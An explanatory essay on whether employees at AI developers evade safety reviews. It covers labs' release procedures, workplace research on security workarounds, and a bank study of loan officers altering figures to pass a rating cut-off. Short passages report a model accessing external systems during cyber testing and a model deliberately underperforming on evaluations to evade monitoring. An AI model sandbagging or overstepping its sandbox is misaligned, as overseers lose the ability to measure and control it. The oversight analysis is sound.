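# Do staff at AI developers bypass safety teams that refuse requests?

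## What safety teams at AI developers review and how they can be bypassed

Companies that build large AI models employ people to find and limit the risks of those models. Some test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Others look for signs that a model deceives its users, build filters that stop misuse, or guard the files that contain the model. The staff who do this work, including security engineers, make up the company's *safety function*. At the largest developers, they also take part in a *release review*, the internal check that a model or product must pass before the company deploys it.

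A manager at an AI developer could bypass the safety team by not telling it about a feature. Suppose the safety team delays another team's shopping agent by three weeks because nobody has tested what it does when a web page contains hidden instructions, and a competitor launches first. A month later, a manager who has heard about the delay has a smaller feature that may or may not need review. She can ask the safety team and risk the same delay, or decide that the feature is too minor to mention. If refusals lead enough managers to stay silent, a strict safety team will see less of what the company ships and may catch fewer dangers than a more lenient team would. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from outside AI, including from corporate IT departments and banks.

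### What the safety function does

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safety work into three stages of a model's life. During research, staff contain models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). For internal use, they test a model's alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) and monitor its behaviour. Once customers have access, they guard against misuse and misalignment at scale.

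Security staff add controls that engineers work under every day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, includes encryption of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), multi-party approval for access to them, detailed logging, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. Engineers may go through a release review only a few times a year. Much of the research on how employees get around safety staff is about everyday rules, so applying it to release decisions requires some care.

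Outsiders cannot always tell which team does what. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### One review from start to finish

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a review in detail. It covers only severe harms in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it opens a new kind of route.

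A review starts when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, any internal-only agent that is a substantial step up in capability, and any old model whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when customers become able to train it further. The shopping agent would qualify only if its new features meant that the earlier reports on the underlying model no longer reasonably applied. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in ambiguous cases, but only after someone refers them to the group.

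Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the advisory group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains.

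The group then gives advice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. The group can recommend deployment, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

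The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can require reports.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's GPT-6 Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. On September 1, OpenAI's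 *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and the company released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists protections that include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

Models with Critical capability require safeguards during development as well as at release, so their review has to begin long before there is a product. OpenAI wants to go further, and argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company is still working on the rules for this, and eWeek reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

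### Who has the last word

Anthropic's main review is a Risk Report, which in-house experts draft every three to six months under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than their predecessors did. A new release does not by itself require a Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

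Colleagues comment on the draft, and the report goes with their comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on the risk assessment and any resulting deployment plans. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, are told afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The officer therefore shares the power to decide, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

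Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) requires approval before some models are released but doesn't name who gives it. Staff assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment to see whether it has reached any "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If it has, staff must supply a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can be deployed only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument. High-risk internal deployments need the same acceptance where the concern is misalignment or automated AI research.

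In the framework's three-sentence section on governance, Google DeepMind does not state whether safety staff control the deciding body or only report to it. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through separate launch reviews.

This vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

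*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, uses a different measure and reports a more favorable result. Nine of the same twelve companies have conditions for halting a deployment, and all twelve have some measure for accountability. A company can evidently commit to halting a deployment without making clear who would order it. Both studies used 2025 versions of the companies' policies, which are older than the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts, and Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match what companies do.

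### Gatekeepers and enablers

A safety function with a *gatekeeper posture* judges proposals and can refuse them, while one with an *enabler posture* helps teams reach their goals more safely and rarely or never refuses. These are the ends of a range, and safety functions within one company can fall at different points on it. OpenAI's advisory group leans toward the enabler end. It can tell leadership that safeguards fall short, but it cannot hold up a launch, and it aims to minimize disruption. OpenAI also has a gate, the blocking evaluation it introduced for Astra and similar models.

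Whether colleagues see a safety team as a helper or a gatekeeper also depends partly on past practice. A team that has a formal veto but never uses it may seem like a helper. An adviser can worry a product manager as much as a team with a veto if the chief executive always follows the adviser's objections.

### Evasion, override and partner bypass

A *workaround* is a way of getting a task done that avoids a required control. For example, an engineer might copy data to an unmonitored machine because the approved one is slow, or a manager might describe a new model as a minor update to keep it out of review. *Shadow IT* is technology that employees use for work without the approval of the department responsible for it, such as a personal account with an outside chatbot. *Shadow security* refers to the protective measures that employees sometimes devise themselves when they still care about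 the risk but think the official rules are impossible to follow.

An *override* is a decision by someone senior to proceed despite a safety objection or without the required review. OpenAI's chief executive breaks no rule by proceeding without the advisory group, but an engineer who did so would commit a violation that any colleague could report. If overrides become routine, the result may be what organisational researchers call *decoupling*, in which a company keeps a formal policy or team but ignores it when making decisions.

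Engineers and product managers can avoid a safety team's review, executives can overrule its objections, and a partner company with its own access to a model can release it without the developer's review, as journalists reported of Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4. The question of whether staff avoid safety teams that refuse requests concerns only the first of these. When an executive overrules a safety team, the team has already done its review and the executive has heard its objection. A partner's staff may never have met the safety team, and the remedy there lies largely in the contract, which is presumably why Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer check major deployment partnerships against the policy.

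Consulting the safety team late and overruling its objection need different remedies. A more approachable team might lead a nervous product manager to ask earlier, but it would do little about a chief executive who has read the objection and wants to launch anyway.

### Coverage, detection and authority

A safety review prevents harm only if the risky release reaches the reviewers, they recognise the danger, and the company acts on their findings. *Coverage* is the share of risky releases that reach reviewers in time and with accurate information. *Detection* is the chance that reviewers recognise a danger in what reaches them. *Authority* is the chance that a recognised danger changes the company's decision. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a review prevents harm from a risky release.

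Some models can go without a full safety review even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models derived from one below its High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has jumped, and the people who built the derived model will often be the first to have such a reason. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. Anthropic can start using a model internally between two Risk Reports, but it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. These exceptions are sensible because fully reviewing every small change would be impractical. But they depend on someone judging that the work is minor, and a team that fears a refusal has a motive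 to judge it that way.

Whether reviewers detect a model's abilities depends more on the state of evaluation science than on relations between colleagues. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A product team that submits everything honestly and on time cannot help reviewers find an ability that the model has hidden from both teams.

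The power to refuse releases gives a safety team more control over the ones it reviews, but may also lead to it reviewing fewer. A team that never refuses might review nearly every release and change few of them. The choice between gatekeeper and enabler depends on how strong this tradeoff is.

Coverage is also the hardest of the three to observe, because a release that nobody submitted doesn't appear in the review's files. Companies depend largely on staff to report such releases. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, names at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's line of command who can receive them, and updates its board every quarter. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review should catch a skipped step but would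 probably miss decoupling, because it doesn't assess the substance of decisions. Anthropic decides whether to disclose a violation publicly, so outsiders who want to know how often employees avoid a control have to start with other industries, where researchers have been able to ask employees.

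## Why employees work around security controls

Employees who admit to breaking a security rule often say that following it would have delayed their work. When a control takes more time or effort than an employee will put up with, she finds another way to finish the task, and the security team no longer sees what she is doing.

At one large multinational company, a new member of a team waited about four months for access to the systems he needed. He used his colleagues' logins in the meantime, so the access records would have shown only their names. An employee described this in one of the 118 interviews that Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014).

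### What employees did at one company

The company used an email newsletter to invite all its staff to take part. Its chief information security officer encouraged them to volunteer and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they revealed. The researchers scheduled interviews with the first 120 people who replied and paid each participant the equivalent of $40. Participants worked in the US or UK, in jobs up to lower-middle management, in departments such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. The interviewers spent about 50 minutes with each person, asking about the company's security policies without encouraging anyone to confess to breaking them.

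The researchers had already identified three causes of non-compliance from the same interviews. Some employees didn't know about a risk or a rule. Others knew the rule but found that following it took too much time or effort. In other cases, employees could not comply because the official mechanism did not let them do what the policy required.

Kirlappos and colleagues counted how many participants described each kind of problem:

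| Problem | Participants | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 | 43 participants turned to unofficial methods, such as asking senders to disguise a file's type so that it would pass the filter |
| Following the rule slowed their work | 47 | Copied files to an unencrypted memory stick |
| IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | 13 participants mentioned the use of colleagues' accounts |
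| They had too many passwords to remember | 37 | Wrote the passwords down |
| Systems did not adapt when circumstances changed | 28 | Let a colleague into an email account during a long absence |

These are counts of people who brought up a problem in conversation, so they don't show how often employees across the company broke each rule. Volunteers who answer a newsletter from the security department may also care more about security than their colleagues do.

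All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active measures to protect it. Even those who broke a rule often substituted their own protection. The employee with the unencrypted memory stick deleted the files after transferring them, and people who wrote down their passwords tried to protect the paper. The researchers warned that such shadow security can give employees a false sense of safety, since they may not understand the risks well enough to choose a measure that works.

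A company that sees all rule-breaking as carelessness will probably respond with more training. That could help employees who don't know a rule, but not those who know it and have no time to follow it. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that these employees may see the training as more time wasted on security, and then ignore even advice that is easy to follow.

Some employees had first raised concerns through official channels, and the response gave them little reason to report the next problem. Eight participants felt that the security concerns they reported went unnoticed, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve the company's arrangements. One participant had pointed out that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files. He had raised several issues over time and said "you never get anywhere with them".

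Line managers helped the workarounds spread. Fifty-seven participants said that their teams worked out what security required by talking to their manager or to each other, and 29 said that managers decided who had access to data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues found that managers also valued productivity above security and were complicit in the unofficial practices. The participant who disguised file types said it was the first trick someone had taught him, so new employees in such a team may learn the workaround before they learn the rule.

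The security department had no effective channel for complaints, so it heard few and could easily have thought that its policies were working. Widespread minor rule-breaking also makes real attacks harder to spot. If a dozen employees regularly log in as each other, one more unusual login attracts little attention.

*"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) reports more examples of the same pattern from interviews in a different organisation. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis, also titled *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2016), used 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations, and concluded that trust between employees tends to take priority over security. Lending a colleague a login is a favour, and refusing may seem like accusing them of being untrustworthy.

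### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham proposed in *The Compliance Budget* (2008) that employees' willingness to follow security rules is limited, and that companies should manage it as they manage money. Employees weigh the burden of a rule against what they think it achieves. They comply up to a certain point, then comply less. A company can shift that point by changing how employees see the burdens and benefits, or it can save their effort for the rules that matter most.

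One employee in the shadow-security interviews carried two company laptops because he couldn't do his whole job on either one. Kirlappos and colleagues expected this kind of arrangement to quickly wear out an employee's willingness to follow security rules. He might eventually travel with only the less restricted laptop and do everything on it.

The budget model implies that one department's demands can make employees less willing to comply with another's. Suppose an engineer has spent her morning on a privacy form, an expired access token and a mandatory course. If the safety team then asks for a two-page description of her experiment, she may skip it even though the request is reasonable and she has no complaint about the team. A safety team that wants to know why people avoid it would therefore need to look at other departments' demands as well as its own.

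The budget is difficult to measure, however. If the only sign that an employee has reached her limit is that she breaks a rule, the limit doesn't explain why she broke it. The model also fits delay better than refusal. An employee can make up for a slow procedure by working late, but after a refusal she cannot both obey and finish the task. For her, this is closer to the cases in which compliance was impossible. The 53 participants whose work ran into a security block were in roughly this position, although they were usually stopped by an automatic restriction rather than by a person who had considered their case.

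### Why employees don't ask for permission

Companies often have a procedure for approving new software, and employees often ignore it. *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) drew on 450 usable survey responses and 32 interviews with employees at the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm. Up to 63% of respondents reported using some form of shadow IT, depending on the type of technology and what they used it for.

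The firm's rules were fairly permissive. Employees could install outside software if they typed in a reason, and the firm checked installed software against a list of forbidden programs. They could also submit a program to an online service desk, which would approve it after checking things like its licence and vendor. Even employees who knew the policy seldom seemed to submit programs to the desk.

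One manager who worked with clients said he did not know who the IT department was. If he asked it for permission to install a program, it might refuse, and he would then be unable to do a client's project. "So by approaching IT, you enter a negotiation you need to win," he said. If he didn't ask, he could install the program, type in that a client project required it, and carry on.

His account is the closest in these studies to the worry that staff will bypass strict safety teams. He avoided asking because he might be refused. But he was one of 32 people, and he was describing strangers whose decision he couldn't predict. He might have risked asking someone he knew.

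Most of the other reasons had little to do with refusal. Ten of the 32 interviewees needed a function that the approved tools lacked, eight were used to a particular program, and four had clients who required one. Five described getting around an obstacle, such as picking up a phone to open a website that their work computer blocked. Many didn't know they were avoiding anything. Seventeen were unfamiliar with the policy, and only six could define shadow IT. Interviewees did know about the dangers, and 23 mentioned data leaks. Van Acken and colleagues call the difference between what employees knew and what they did an "awareness-action gap". They interviewed nobody from the IT department, so the study doesn't show how often the department refused requests.

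Employees may be more likely to work around security controls when they work away from the security team. In *Beyond the Office Walls*, Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) interviewed 20 people who worked remotely for all or part of the week. Each compared their own idea of good security, which came from past incidents, qualifications and outside advice, with the organisation's idea, which they had learned from training and colleagues. How closely the two matched helped determine whether they followed a rule, ignored it or devised a substitute. Alromaih and colleagues stress the value of informal conversations about security. These are harder to keep up when people work from home, so remote employees may never hear the reason for a rule.

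### Unapproved AI tools

Chatbots have made shadow IT much easier, because an employee needs only a browser and a free account. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people including more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, and 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, gives more of the survey's results. Employees relied more on free public tools (70%) than on tools from their employer (42%). Some 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

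Some of those who hid their use may have done so because they worried a manager would think less of their work, not to avoid a security team. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

Employees who find their own AI tools have not necessarily had a request refused. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the career platform Resume Now, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves, and 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, as HCAMag reported in *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

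Only 21% had clear guidelines that fitted their work. *Lurking in the shadows: the costs of unapproved AI tools*, in the *Journal of Accountancy*, describes a survey in which 52% of employees had approved AI tools but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. Among users of unapproved tools who had shared possibly sensitive information, 57% said their direct managers knew about it.

Other employees knowingly break a ban. The software company PagerDuty found that 66% of office professionals had used AI tools for work that they thought were not permitted, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. The survey shows that a ban doesn't stop everyone, but not how many people it stops or whether it makes anyone more secretive. Sometimes the ban comes after the behaviour. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 because it had discovered employees uploading sensitive source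 code to a public chatbot.

A ban also burdens some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can replace slow screen-reader work. Eight of them worked at companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of the eight used it secretly. As at the multinational, a manager who saw the benefits helped keep such use hidden. One participant who sometimes supervised others had ignored it a few times and expected to keep doing so if the staff used AI responsibly and their work improved.

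Security teams can lose track of AI use even when nobody is hiding it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of the risks to critical infrastructure, points out that suppliers now build AI features into software that companies have already approved. An employee may start sending data to a model because a new button has appeared in a familiar program.

### Refusals and unfair refusals

A refusal can discourage people from asking again even if they think it was fair. Suppose the manager described earlier, whose small feature may or may not need a safety review, expects that asking would delay her by three days. She also sees a 20% chance of a refusal, which would waste 30 days of work. Her expected loss from asking is nine days, three from the delay and six from the possible refusal. If she says nothing, she sees a 10% chance of being found out, with consequences that seem to her as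 bad as losing 50 days, so her expected loss is five days. She will ask only if her concern about the risk, or her sense of obligation to the company, outweighs the four days she would save by staying silent. If a refusal leads her to double her estimate of the chance of another to 40%, that difference grows to ten days.

The numbers are only an illustration, but a safety team can change several of the factors behind them. Faster reviews reduce the delay. Better monitoring raises the chance that someone finds out about a bypass. Fair treatment could strengthen the manager's sense of obligation, and clear criteria could let her predict a refusal before she has done 30 days of work. A team could therefore make asking more attractive while still refusing dangerous requests.

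None of the security studies above compares employees who were refused fairly with those who were refused unfairly. The ethics boards that review research on human subjects, called institutional review boards in the United States, offer a closer parallel to a release review, because they judge one proposal at a time and can turn it down. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argued in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that when boards treat researchers unjustly, some researchers respond by deceiving them, and the boards will rarely detect it. Boards that are too zealous in protecting research subjects could therefore encourage misconduct.

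Relias Media's *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* describes a survey in which Koocher and Keith-Spiegel sent more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires to researchers. Between 400 and 600 replied, and some described what they had done. One researcher, who felt that his review board had mistreated him, appealed twice without success. He then submitted a paper with contrived data and stated that his procedures had met the board's requirements. Others filled their applications with boring detail and left out anything controversial. Another routinely began collecting data before she had approval because she thought the reviews took too long.

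Only the first of these cases clearly involved a refusal. The researcher who started early was frustrated by delay, and those who left out controversial details wanted a smoother review. Koocher does not hold boards responsible for researchers' misconduct, but he thinks they can address the sense of unfairness. In his experience, most people get angry at a board that is slow or unresponsive, gives ambiguous feedback, or objects without a clear basis.

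He also described an objection that ended well. He had wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, whether they ever worried about dying. A physician on the board said that nobody could ask children such a question, and other members began to have doubts. Koocher's team was able to reply that researchers elsewhere had already asked hundreds of children the question with no reported ill effects, and this evidence persuaded the board to let the study go ahead.

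The ethics-board research is suggestive, but it can't show how common deception is or how much of it results from unfairness. Researchers with a grievance had more reason to write in, and those who had deceived a board had a motive to call it unjust. The summary of the underlying grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes the collection of real incidents as a pilot project. It also proposes an experiment in which people would read about a researcher's misconduct after a just or unjust board decision. The hypothesis was that readers would judge the misconduct less serious, and sympathize more with the researcher, if the board had been unjust. Such an experiment would measure what people excuse, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

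General research on workplace rules gives fairness more support. Surveys in a division of a multinational bank and across many US companies compared two reasons for obeying rules. One is that employees expect managers to notice what they do and reward or punish them for it. The other is that employees see managers as legitimate, meaning entitled to set the rules, and feel that the company shares their values. Legitimacy and shared values were generally more strongly related to rule-following. They also better explained whether employees followed rules when nobody would know, which is the situation of a manager who could leave a feature out of review. Further research found that employees' views of legitimacy and shared values depended mainly on whether they thought the company made decisions through fair procedures.

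These relationships don't prove that making a procedure fairer will make employees more obedient, because people who are loyal to their employer may both think well of its managers and follow its rules. The national survey used supervisors' ratings of many employees' behaviour as well as the employees' own reports.

### Detection and punishment

Surveillance and sanctions do affect whether employees follow rules. In the national survey, employees who expected managers to notice their behaviour were more likely to follow rules and less likely to break them. Detection and punishment together mattered more for self-reported ordinary compliance than legitimacy and shared values did.

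Research on security policies supports this. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) combined 95 papers on why employees comply with such policies. They found that certainty of detection and severity of punishment both had medium-sized relationships with compliance, between 0.30 and 0.50. A smaller version of the analysis (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) covered 25 studies and gives figures for individual factors. Each figure is an average correlation, adjusted for measurement error and weighted by sample size. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that compliance falls as the factor rises.

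| Factor in the 2017 analysis | Relationship with compliance |
|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 0.571 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.543 |
| Belief that others expect compliance | 0.536 |
| Commitment of top management | 0.470 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.411 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.325 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.111 |
| Rewards | 0.048 |
| Cost of complying | −0.331 |

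Employees who find security rules more burdensome comply less, and those who expect punishment for breaking them comply more. The two relationships are about equally strong. This fits the interviews, in which employees broke rules they understood because following them took too long. Commitment from top management has a stronger relationship with compliance than either. If a chief executive routinely overrides the safety team, other employees may conclude that they needn't take its reviews seriously.

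The evidence from the two analyses is more consistent for certainty of detection than for severity of punishment, which had a small effect in the 2017 analysis but a medium one in the larger 2019 analysis. The type of policy studied may partly explain the difference. In the 2017 analysis, the relationship between severity and compliance was 0.286 in studies of general security policy, but only 0.044 in studies of specific rules, such as those on backups or anti-virus software.

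The figures at the top of the table are less informative than they look, because most of the 25 studies measured whether employees intended to comply, and only five measured self-reported compliance. Employees with a favourable attitude to complying will naturally say they intend to. The 2017 analysis also left out studies of misuse and other rule-breaking, and none of its 17 categories covers whether employees thought a decision was fair, so it can't show whether fairness matters more than punishment.

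Kirlappos and colleagues doubt that punishment can work for everyday security rules, because too many employees break the rules for a company to discipline them all, and monitoring everyone would be expensive. That objection is weaker for AI releases, because a developer launches far fewer models and features than its employees send emails. An auditor could compare the list of launches with the list of reviews, which would catch a manager who skipped a review but miss one who submitted [a misleading description](#) of her feature.

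Punishment can also make people less willing to talk. One interviewee at the Dutch firm realised partway through why the interviews were anonymous, and said he thought people would "really get punished for this kind of stuff". A company that punishes every late request for review gives employees a reason to keep quiet if they forgot to ask in time. It could avoid this by treating people who come forward late more leniently than those who conceal a release.

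### How far this applies to AI engineers

AI engineers have more ways around a control than most of the employees in these studies. Many run their own infrastructure, so they can set up a machine, create an account or change a permission without asking an IT department. They can also move work to systems with looser rules. At the Dutch firm, seven of the 21 client-facing interviewees worked on clients' laptops, where their own employer didn't control the software. An AI engineer could similarly run an experiment on a computing cluster that the safety team doesn't monitor.

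Some controls at AI developers are harder to avoid. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to model weights, so an engineer would need a colleague's help to get around that rule. Kirlappos's finding about trust between employees suggests that colleagues might help, particularly if they all thought the rule was pointless.

Technical knowledge could make engineers more careful or less. Eight of the 32 interviewees at the Dutch firm were more cautious about unapproved software because they understood the risks. But van Acken and colleagues also cite research in which experts ignored security warnings after weighing the effort against the likely harm. An engineer who knows a model well may be right that a particular test is unnecessary, or may overlook a danger outside her field.

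Shadow security probably has a counterpart in AI development. A product team that expects a long wait for the safety team might run its own tests for harmful outputs and then launch. Its engineers would probably be better at this than office workers are at protecting memory sticks, and the tests might find real problems. But the safety team would not see the results, and the product team might not think to test for dangers such as a model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

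Employees are probably less likely to evade release reviews than everyday security rules. Reviews happen much less often, so product teams are less likely to lose patience with them. A major launch is also public and involves many people, which makes it much harder to hide than a borrowed login. And a product manager whose launch is refused can appeal to an executive, who may have the authority to overrule the decision, while an employee whose computer blocks a file usually has no such option. Refusals at an AI developer may therefore lead to more overrides and fewer workarounds than IT restrictions do.

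The risk of evasion is probably greatest in smaller decisions, such as whether a feature is minor or whether an internal experiment needs approval. These decisions come up often, few people see them, and the person making them usually wants to go ahead. They most resemble the situations in which employees elsewhere avoided controls.

Most of the employees in these studies were dealing with slow systems, standing rules or departments they didn't know. Few described a reviewer who had considered their particular request, promptly refused it and explained why. There is therefore much stronger evidence that burdensome controls lead to workarounds than that reasoned refusals do.

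## How people pass a review without meeting its purpose

An employee who submits her work for review can still prevent the reviewers from judging it properly. She can change the facts on the form until it produces the answer she wants. She can look for a test her work is likely to pass or a reviewer likely to approve it, or argue that the rule doesn't cover her work. A senior manager can change the threshold or the way the company measures the risk. The records will then show a completed review or a valid exemption, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

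### Changing the inputs until the answer is yes

The most detailed measurements of this behaviour come from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), a study of 242,011 consumer loan applications made at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and a computer produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a fixed cut-off, the computer rejected the application. The officer could not overrule the rejection, but could change the details and request a new rating. The bank's 5,634 officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application.

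Officers had good reason to keep trying. Their bonus, up to 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one step, so getting the customer past the cut-off mattered most.

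On May 4, 2009, when the cut-off was 11, one officer made five entries for a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000:

| Time | Customer's debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Computer rejected it |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Computer rejected it |
| 4:15 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer withdrew it |
| 4:15 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Computer rejected it |
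| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Accepted |

An officer might honestly correct a customer's debts once, but she is unlikely to have an honest reason for entering €10,000, then €19,000, then €10,000 again within two minutes.

To catch false figures, the bank's risk managers periodically compared the entries for a random sample of loans with the documents on file. A salary certificate can prove that a customer has an income, but there is no equivalent proof that he has no other debts, so officers who wanted a better rating could leave a debt out. Berg and colleagues found that reductions in a customer's recorded debts and costs predicted default, while increases in recorded income and assets did not.

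### How the cut-off reveals manipulation

Several entries for one application don't prove dishonesty, since people make typing errors. Even customers with the best possible rating needed about 1.45 entries on average. To separate corrections from manipulation, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold.

Customers with a first rating of 11 are slightly riskier than those with a 10 and slightly less risky than those with a 12. If officers were only correcting mistakes, the average number of entries should change gradually from one rating to the next. A sudden jump where the computer starts rejecting applications suggests that the rejections caused the extra entries. To measure the jump, researchers fit a curve to the data on each side of the threshold and calculate the gap between the two curves at the threshold.

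From January 2009, officers made an average of 1.93 entries per application when the first rating was 11, and 2.76 when it was 12. Across versions of the analysis, a first rating on the wrong side of the cut-off led to roughly 29% to 43% more entries.

This method can mislead if people manipulate their position relative to the threshold before the researcher first observes it. An officer who knew the system well might have left out a debt in her very first entry. If many had done so, there would be a surplus of first ratings just inside the cut-off and a shortage just outside it. Berg and colleagues tested for this pattern and found no sign of it. Officers generally believed that the bank kept only the last entry, so they had little reason to disguise the first. (One risk-management system in fact stored them all, which is how the study was possible.)

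A change in the cut-off provided another check. Until the end of 2008 the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. In January 2009, worried about the European economy, it tightened the cut-off to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged. Applications first rated 12, which had passed before, now failed, and officers' average number of entries for them rose by 0.83. For applications first rated 15, which had just missed the old cut-off and were now far from the new one, the average fell from 3.23 to 2.73. If something about customers rated 12 had caused the extra entries, it should have caused them in 2008 too.

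The jump shows that rejections led officers to try again, but not that they entered false information. An officer might check a rejected application more carefully than an accepted one and find real mistakes. If so, loans that took many entries should be no riskier than other loans with the same final rating. The researchers therefore looked at how many customers defaulted within a year:

| Final rating of accepted loans | Defaults after one or two entries | Defaults after more than two entries |
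|---|---|---|
| 14, the cut-off until December 2008 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 13, in the same period | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| 10, in the same period | 3.9% | 4.3% |

Extra entries were associated with clearly higher default rates only at the cut-off, where they could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Default rates were also higher when officers made entries in quick succession, which left little time to check anything with the customer. A customer's first rating predicted default better than the change between the first and last ratings, so the revisions seem to have added little information.

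Among all accepted loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of entries (from 1 to 2.63) was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 2.5%. This may understate the manipulation, since loans from officers who had used the system more in the previous three months had higher default rates even for the same number of entries, perhaps because those officers had learned which figures to change.

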